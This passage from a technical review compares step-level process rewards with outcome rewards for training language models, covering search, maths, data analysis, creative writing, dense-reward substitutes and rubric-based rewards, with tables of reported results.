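With the same 5,000 questions, training on step pairs scored 13 points higher than training on outcome rewards. But outcome training on those questions left the model slightly worse than before, and using 10,000 questions raised its score by almost 11 points. Search-R1 used 90,000 questions and scored less than one point higher than the 10,000-question run. The 5,000-question outcome run may therefore have failed or stopped too early, and the step pairs' 2.5-point lead over the 10,000-question run is probably a better measure of their advantage.

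The two kinds of training differ in their data as well as their rewards. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the steps in the preference pairs, while the outcome runs used the policy's own attempts. Imitating the preferred steps added only two points, so copying a stronger model can't explain the whole gain. The comparison doesn't include DPO on pairs of whole GPT-4o attempts, which would have isolated the effect of step labels.

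ReasonRAG also learned faster per GPU-hour than Search-R1, mainly on questions that required combining several documents. On PopQA, where one search is usually enough, the two improved at similar speeds. This suggests that step labels help more when several decisions lead to one answer. The final scores fit this less well, because ReasonRAG led in exact matches by 1.8 points on PopQA and by 1.4 on HotpotQA, whose questions need several searches.

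### Training agents that analyse data

Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Half of each response's reward came from the final answer and half from the average of its step scores. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the verified outcome, the outcome replaced that score. The trained model scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks, and beat models trained with outcome rewards alone or with supervised fine-tuning.

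The two reward schemes also had different effects on the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices of next token are. With outcome rewards alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 updates, and the reward stopped rising. With step scores included, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. Only the policy trained with step scores improved at solving a task at least once in three attempts.

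Ties within a group may partly explain this. The trainer sampled four responses per task, and if a policy solves a task 80% of the time, all four are correct 41% of the time. In those cases the outcome reward has no effect on the update, but the step scores can still favour the response with the cleaner analysis.

### Conditions behind the gains and ties

The table compares the studies that trained a policy. For Uesato and colleagues, it gives the accuracy of a single answer, so that the choice among 96 solutions doesn't affect the result.

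| Study | Policy size | Source of step feedback | Before RL | Outcome feedback | Step feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, GSM8K | 70B | PRM trained on human labels | 58.9% | 68.8% (outcome model) | 65.6% |
| Setlur and colleagues, MATH | 2B and 9B | Continuations by a prover | – | over 7 points lower | over 7 points higher |
| Palandye and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.5B | Reference solutions | 33.1% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
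| Zhang and colleagues, search | 7B | Answers reached from GPT-4o's steps | 22.0% | 32.0% | 34.5% |
| Qiu and colleagues, DABench | 7B | PRM trained on a language model's labels | – | lower | 78.7% |

Step feedback helped the smaller policies but not the largest, which also had the highest starting success rate of the three in the table. One reason is that a weak policy fails more often, and step scores can rank failed responses. At a success rate of 20%, a group of five responses contains no correct answer about a third of the time. But size, starting accuracy, task, labels and training method all changed together, so their effects can't be separated using the table.

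The quality of the labels matters at least as much. A program checked the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's steps against known values, so the policy had no PRM mistakes to exploit. DataPRM was trained on the kind of task it later scored, and the verified answer corrected its score for the last step. General PRMs did worse than majority voting on data analysis, and RL could amplify their mistakes.

Palandye et al. and Qiu et al. averaged the step scores into one reward per response, and GRPO then gave every token in that response the same advantage. Their gains therefore support partial credit for whole responses and don't depend on crediting individual steps. ReasonRAG and the progress rewards scored steps separately, so they are better evidence for step-level credit.

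All of this evidence on training comes from fairly short tasks. GSM8K solutions take between 2 and 11 steps, and ReasonRAG's training searches averaged 2.7 rounds. Outcome rewards may become less useful as tasks grow longer or answers become harder to check. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that final answers are enough in maths but that step feedback is often the main signal in medicine, finance and science. It cites MolReasoner, a chemistry model that could not learn from sparse outcome rewards alone, but the remedy was to do supervised fine-tuning first, not to add step rewards.

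Few of these comparisons count all the labelling and compute that step feedback requires. Lightman and colleagues come closest for human labels, because stopping at the first mistake kept the work similar to that of labelling outcomes. In their search experiments, Setlur and colleagues count the extra steps the policy samples. Their sixfold reduction in RL covers only training iterations, which leaves out the continuations needed to train the verifier. ReasonRAG's GPU-hours cover training but not GPT-4o's tree search. Qiu and colleagues report how many tokens DataPRM uses but don't give outcome-only training the same extra compute. The program that Palandye and colleagues use takes almost no compute, but it needs a worked solution for every problem.

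## Tasks with no intermediate steps to score

A trainer can score every word of any response, but these scores are useful as process rewards only if they add information that the overall score lacks, such as which step went wrong. For some tasks, no person or program can supply that information.

A task may have no intermediate steps worth scoring for four main reasons. Some tasks consist of a single decision, such as choosing a label. Others produce long text with no agreed unit to score, such as a poem or a translation. An essay has clear units, its paragraphs, but a reader can't judge one paragraph without the others. Finally, a model may write out reasoning steps before it answers that have little to do with the quality of the answer.

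### One decision, one reward

Suppose the task is to label a film review as positive or negative. If a response has $T$ steps with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$, step-level training maximizes their sum. The label is the only step, so $T = 1$ and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = r_1 = R,$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward. Marking the step and marking the answer are the same act.

Rewarding the change in expected success makes no difference either. The single step earns $R - V_0$, and the constant $V_0$ disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. It also doesn't reduce noise, because all the variance is in that one step. A PRM trained on one-step responses has the same labels and loss as an outcome reward model.

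Short answers of several tokens also have almost no intermediate steps to score. If the answer is "New York City", nobody can mark "New" right or wrong until the model writes the next word, and by then the answer is almost complete.

A long text can also count as one decision. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that much of the work on preference training treats the prompt as the situation and the complete response as a single action, a setup called a contextual bandit problem. In this setup, even a ten-page report has one step and one reward. A trainer can always divide the response into smaller steps, but then needs a way to score them.

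### Poems, arguments and plans

A poem has lines, phrases and words, and none is obviously the right unit to score. A line that looks weak may set up a rhyme two lines later. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining process rewards as one of their drawbacks. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that step labels may be infeasible for summaries and dialogue. People have no clear standard for judging one segment of such text, though they can compare whole responses fairly easily.

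In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had two workers mark the errors in each of 300 long answers to factual questions. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement. A trainer can therefore score factual accuracy sentence by sentence, even if nobody can score style that way.

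The paragraphs of an argument are easy to separate but hard to check alone. We can check 4 × 2 = 8 without reading the next line, but a paragraph that concedes an opponent's best point may strengthen an essay if the next paragraph answers it and ruin the essay if nothing does. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that process rewards based on hand-written criteria often need an objective reference answer, which most essays lack.

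A judge can check some steps in a written plan for a poem, but the result may not show whether the poem is good. A plan can correctly state that "rain" rhymes with "lane", for example, and the poem that uses the rhyme can still be dull. A muddled plan can also come before a good poem, whereas a false step in a maths solution usually leads to a wrong answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends outcome rewards for simple tasks. It finds process reward models (PRMs) most valuable for multi-step reasoning, especially when the final answer is either right or wrong but the steps vary in quality. Writing a poem or an essay fits neither case, because the task isn't simple, the quality of the result is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed way to score the parts.

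### Marking errors inside an answer

The most direct substitute for step labels is to have people mark the faulty parts of a response. Wu, Hu and colleagues did this for three kinds of error. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text within sentences, false or unverifiable statements by sentence, and missing information for the answer as a whole. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind. Apart from the KL penalty, the total reward for a response is

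$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j} w_k\,R_k(x,y,j),$$

where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score of the $j$-th unit for error type $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that type. With a single error type and the whole response as the only unit, the sum has one term and the method becomes ordinary training with a reward model.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers that water takes longer to boil there, then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature. A single score of −0.35 for the response penalizes both sentences. The separate accuracy rewards are −0.5 for the first sentence and +0.5 for the second.

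In about six minutes per question, a worker could either mark the errors in one answer or compare four answers in pairs, so the two kinds of feedback can be compared fairly at equal labelling time. On 200 test questions, the policy trained on marked errors gave more complete answers than the policy trained on preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete ones in 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text.

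Workers' overall preferences were much closer. They preferred the answers from marked-error training in 61 comparisons (30.5%) and the other answers in 49 (24.5%), with ties in the remaining 45%. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Recording where the errors were may not be the main reason for the gains. The reward model for completeness identified the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the preference model predicted the workers' overall choice only 57.2% of the time. Specific questions seem to have produced more consistent labels, which would help even without the errors' locations.

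Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing the location of rewards alone. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier to compute the rewards. One policy received a single reward based on the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. These drops add up to the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end, so the two policies had the same total reward apart from a constant.

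Before training, the worst of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.192 across the test prompts. This fell to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The sentence rewards required more calls to the classifier but no extra human judgement. They probably worked well because a classifier can detect an insult before the text is finished, whereas half a poem gives much less indication of how good the whole will be.

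### Spreading one score over the text

Chan and colleagues' method doesn't need scores for unfinished text. Their reward model reads the finished response and gives it one score, $R$. To compute the score, the network draws more heavily on some tokens than on others, and its attention weights record how much. If token $t$ has a share $\alpha_t$ of the attention, its reward is

$$r_t = \alpha_t R, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1.$$

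The shares add up to one, so the response's total reward and the best policy stay the same. But every token's reward has the same sign as $R$. If a poem with one fine line and three bad ones scores −1, the tokens in the fine line get negative rewards too, and large negative rewards if the reward model gave them high attention weights.

The comparison included a baseline that splits the score equally among all tokens, which adds no information about which tokens are good. The table gives the average reward during PPO training, so it partly measures how quickly each policy learned.

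| Task | Score at the end | Split equally | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On dialogue, the equal split produced 86% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from giving PPO rewards earlier and more often, and little from identifying the important words. Chan and colleagues found that PPO's critic made smaller errors when rewards arrived throughout the response. GRPO has no critic, so it would probably benefit less. The attention weights mattered on film reviews, where the equal split did worse than a single reward at the end. On summaries, the three methods were hard to tell apart.

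*RED* (2024) rewards each token with the change it makes to the reward model's score, so a weak phrase in a good response can get a negative reward. However, the method uses the reward model to score unfinished text, and that model was trained on complete responses.

Yin and colleagues train a reward model to score short segments. A new segment begins wherever the language model finds the next token hard to predict, so "New York City" would probably stay in one segment. The labels are still comparisons of whole responses. The reward model scores every segment, averages the scores, and learns through the Bradley-Terry loss to give the chosen response the higher average. During PPO training, all tokens in a segment share its reward equally.

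They compared four units of reward on Phi-3 mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length on AlpacaEval (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.9% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

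Smaller units did not always help. Sentence rewards led to longer responses and a lower length-controlled score than a single reward, and token rewards did worse on Arena-Hard. Segment rewards also beat whole-response rewards on two other models, by 6.8 and 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.

The segment model was no better at judging complete responses. When the researchers used it to give one score per response, the policy reached 27.2%, almost the same as with the ordinary reward model. The gain therefore came from where the rewards fell within the response. When they instead used the ordinary reward model to score segments, the policy ended at 14.4%, worse than before training. This is a reason to be cautious about scoring unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, although *RED* uses changes in the score and might avoid the problem.

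The segment method's lead also depends on how it scales the rewards. It adjusts each segment's score by the typical mean and spread at that position in a response. Without scaling, the policy scored 19.6%, well below the policy trained on whole responses. One likely reason is that the reward model learns from average segment scores, while PPO maximizes their sum. If most scores are positive, extra segments raise the sum, just as extra steps do with a PRM. The policy trained without scaling did write longer responses, averaging 2,446 characters.

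### Sentences that several responses share

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenPRM*, estimate the value of a sentence by comparing many responses that contain it. They sample 64 responses to a prompt, score each with existing outcome reward models, and split them into sentences. Where responses begin in nearly the same way, the program merges the matching sentences into a tree. The value of a sentence is the average score of all responses that pass through it:

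$$V(p) = \frac{1}{|L(p)|}\sum_{k \in L(p)} R_k,$$

where $L(p)$ is the set of responses that contain sentence $p$ at that point in the tree.

Suppose eight of the 64 rain poems open with almost the same line and average a score of 0.6, while five open with another line and average 0.2. The first opening becomes the chosen half of a pair and the second the rejected half. If a line appears in only one poem, its value is just that poem's score. The method therefore works best when responses resemble each other, which is less likely for poems than for factual answers.

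This averaging suits the paragraphs of an argument because it scores a concession by the quality of the essays that contain it. But the information still comes entirely from scores for complete responses. GRPO gives the same kind of credit to shared openings, but OpenPRM stores that credit in a reward model.

On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, further training on pairs from the trees raised one reward model's score from 87.6% to 91.1%. Training on ordinary outcome pairs raised it to 88.4%. Some of the larger gain from tree pairs may come from having more data, however. OpenPRM was trained on tree pairs together with HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences, and for a Llama model, the reported score for outcome pairs is identical to the score for HelpSteer2 alone (86.8%).

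The final model relied less on length. The correlation between its scores and response length was 0.05, compared with 0.37 for the reward model it started from.

Zhang and colleagues used OpenPRM to choose among finished responses and to guide search, but not to train a policy. With Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the best of 16 responses raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.6% to 35.8%. A search that scored each sentence as the model wrote it reached 39.9% with about the same compute. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, choosing among finished responses raised accuracy from 76.5% to 80.7%, but the sentence search lowered it to 75.6%. Many of these instructions, such as word limits, apply to the whole response, so sentence scores may not reliably predict whether the response will comply.

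Translation can use a similar approach. According to Zheng and colleagues, MT-RewardTree builds preference pairs of single tokens by searching over possible translations and evaluating them automatically. Trainers don't have to agree on what counts as a step in a translation, but they must have an automatic measure of translation quality that they can trust.

### Rubrics for whole responses

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, such as "mentions the main side effect" for a medical answer. It divides a judgement by criterion instead of by position in the text. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that verifiers are useful only where there is a ground truth to check against, and rubrics are a common substitute where there is none.

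Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. In one version of the method, a judge model checks each criterion separately and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

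For the rain poem, the criteria might be four lines (essential), about rain (essential), a fresh image (important), a rhyme (optional) and no clichés (pitfall). A poem that fails only on the image and the clichés scores 2.3 out of 3.9, or 0.59. One that lacks only a rhyme scores 0.92. GRPO then gives every token in a poem the same advantage, including those in the line with the cliché. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula reduces to a verifier.

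In the version that worked best overall, the judge reads the rubric and gives the whole response one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with other forms of training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
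| Judge's score, no extra guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's score, with a rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Judge's score, with a rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Judge's score, with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Every judge gave one number per response, so the 12-point gain over unguided scores came from better judgements rather than more detailed rewards. A reference answer alone accounted for almost eight of those points. Gunjal and colleagues describe even the weakest rubric as significantly better than the reference answer, but the two differ by only 0.3 points.

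HealthBench also favours rubric training somewhat, because it grades with rubrics and because the same model was the judge in training and testing. But in a separate experiment with science questions, rubric training improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, by up to 7% relative to unguided scores, so the gains aren't limited to rubric-based tests. Using the same general criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

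Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics for final responses from rubrics for reasoning steps or actions. Only rubrics for steps or actions are process rewards. The two kinds are easy to confuse because researchers call both "dense", a word that also appears in the title of Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. A reward can be dense because it covers many qualities or because it arrives at many points in the text.

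The table compares the substitutes by what they add to a single overall score.

| Substitute | Source of the detail | Scores parts independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | People judge sentences and phrases | Yes |
| Toxicity changes | A classifier scores the text so far | Partly; the total equals the final score plus a constant |
| Attention shares | The reward model's attention | No; splits the outcome |
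| Segment rewards | Comparisons of whole responses | No; infers the split from outcomes |
| OpenPRM | Average scores of responses with shared sentences | No; averages outcomes |
| Rubric for the whole response | A judge considers separate qualities | No; separates qualities, not steps |
| Rubric for reasoning steps | A judge considers each step | Yes |

Even marking errors in a factual answer isn't quite the same as giving process rewards in math, because each sentence of the answer is part of what the reader receives, while a line of working is only a means of reaching the answer.

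### Adding written reasoning

A trainer can create steps by having the model plan before it writes. For a poem, the model might choose an image, a rhyme scheme and a final line. A PRM could then score each choice, but only with a standard for what makes a choice good.

One option is to sample several poems from each plan and compare their average scores, as is done with continuations of maths steps. This requires only a judge of finished poems, but it is just as noisy as it is for maths. If poems from one plan vary in score with a standard deviation of 1 and a better plan raises the average by 0.2, measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.1 would take 200 poems per plan. The estimates would also repeat the judge's biases, so if the judge overrates long poems, the step "write eight more lines" would earn credit.

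A judge could instead score the plan directly with a rubric. Chen and colleagues say process-level rubrics are meant to catch correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. That makes sense for maths or medicine, where flawed reasoning may fail on the next problem, but less sense for a poem, because readers lose nothing if a good poem came from a clumsy plan.

Summaries and translations can have some intermediate steps to score. If a model lists a report's main facts before summarizing it, a judge can check each fact against the report. A translator's notes on an ambiguous word can likewise be right or wrong. Step rewards could help by showing where a mistake began, but a mistake that matters will usually appear in the final text, where the judge can check it without reading the earlier steps.

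*VersaPRM* shows that step scores can be useful outside maths when there is a correct answer. On multiple-choice law questions, using its scores to weight the votes for each answer improved accuracy by 7.9% over majority voting, compared with 1.3% for a PRM trained on maths. This result concerns choosing among finished answers, and it doesn't apply to legal essays.

For writing, translation and summarization, a direct test would keep the policy, judge and compute the same and change only whether the reasoning receives its own reward. Neither *VersaPRM* nor the rubric experiments of Gunjal and colleagues did this. Without such a test, there is little reason to expect large gains from scoring the reasoning, particularly for creative writing.

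### More responses, finer scores or better judges

Without step rewards, trainers can still compare more responses, collect finer scores or improve the judge. In the controlled comparisons described earlier, the best listwise losses beat all-pairs DPO by only about one to three points on summaries and dialogue, even though open-ended tasks should suit ranked lists, since responses vary in quality by degrees and a reward model rarely gives exact ties. Some developers do use lists, including those of the Starling models, whose reward training used a Plackett-Luce loss over several responses, according to Lambert.

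In the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the choice of judge determined whether pairs (online DPO) or groups (GRPO) scored higher on Arena-Hard. GRPO led by four points with GPT-4o as judge, but DPO led by 62.8% to 59.1% with GPT-4-1106. On AlpacaEval, DPO led with both judges.

Finer scores have a mixed record too. The Llama 3 team dropped the preference margins that Llama 2 had used. In the rubric experiments, a score from 1 to 10 gave the best results, although a weighted sum of 7 to 20 separate checks can take many more values. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune.

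Better judges look more promising. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained two reward models, with accuracies of 57.2% and 70.9%. If errors were independent across judgements, it would take about ten times as many comparisons from the weaker model to reach the same certainty about which of two policies is better. This only illustrates how much a judge's reliability can matter, because the two models answered different questions. Real errors also tend to repeat, so extra comparisons would help less than they would if errors were independent.

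Rubrics improved the accuracy of judges of every size that Gunjal and colleagues tested, and they helped small judges most. Rubrics also save expert time. An annotator who ranks responses has to read every new batch, while a rubric written from one reference answer can be used to score every response the policy later writes to that prompt. In the HealthBench experiment, rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as human-written ones.
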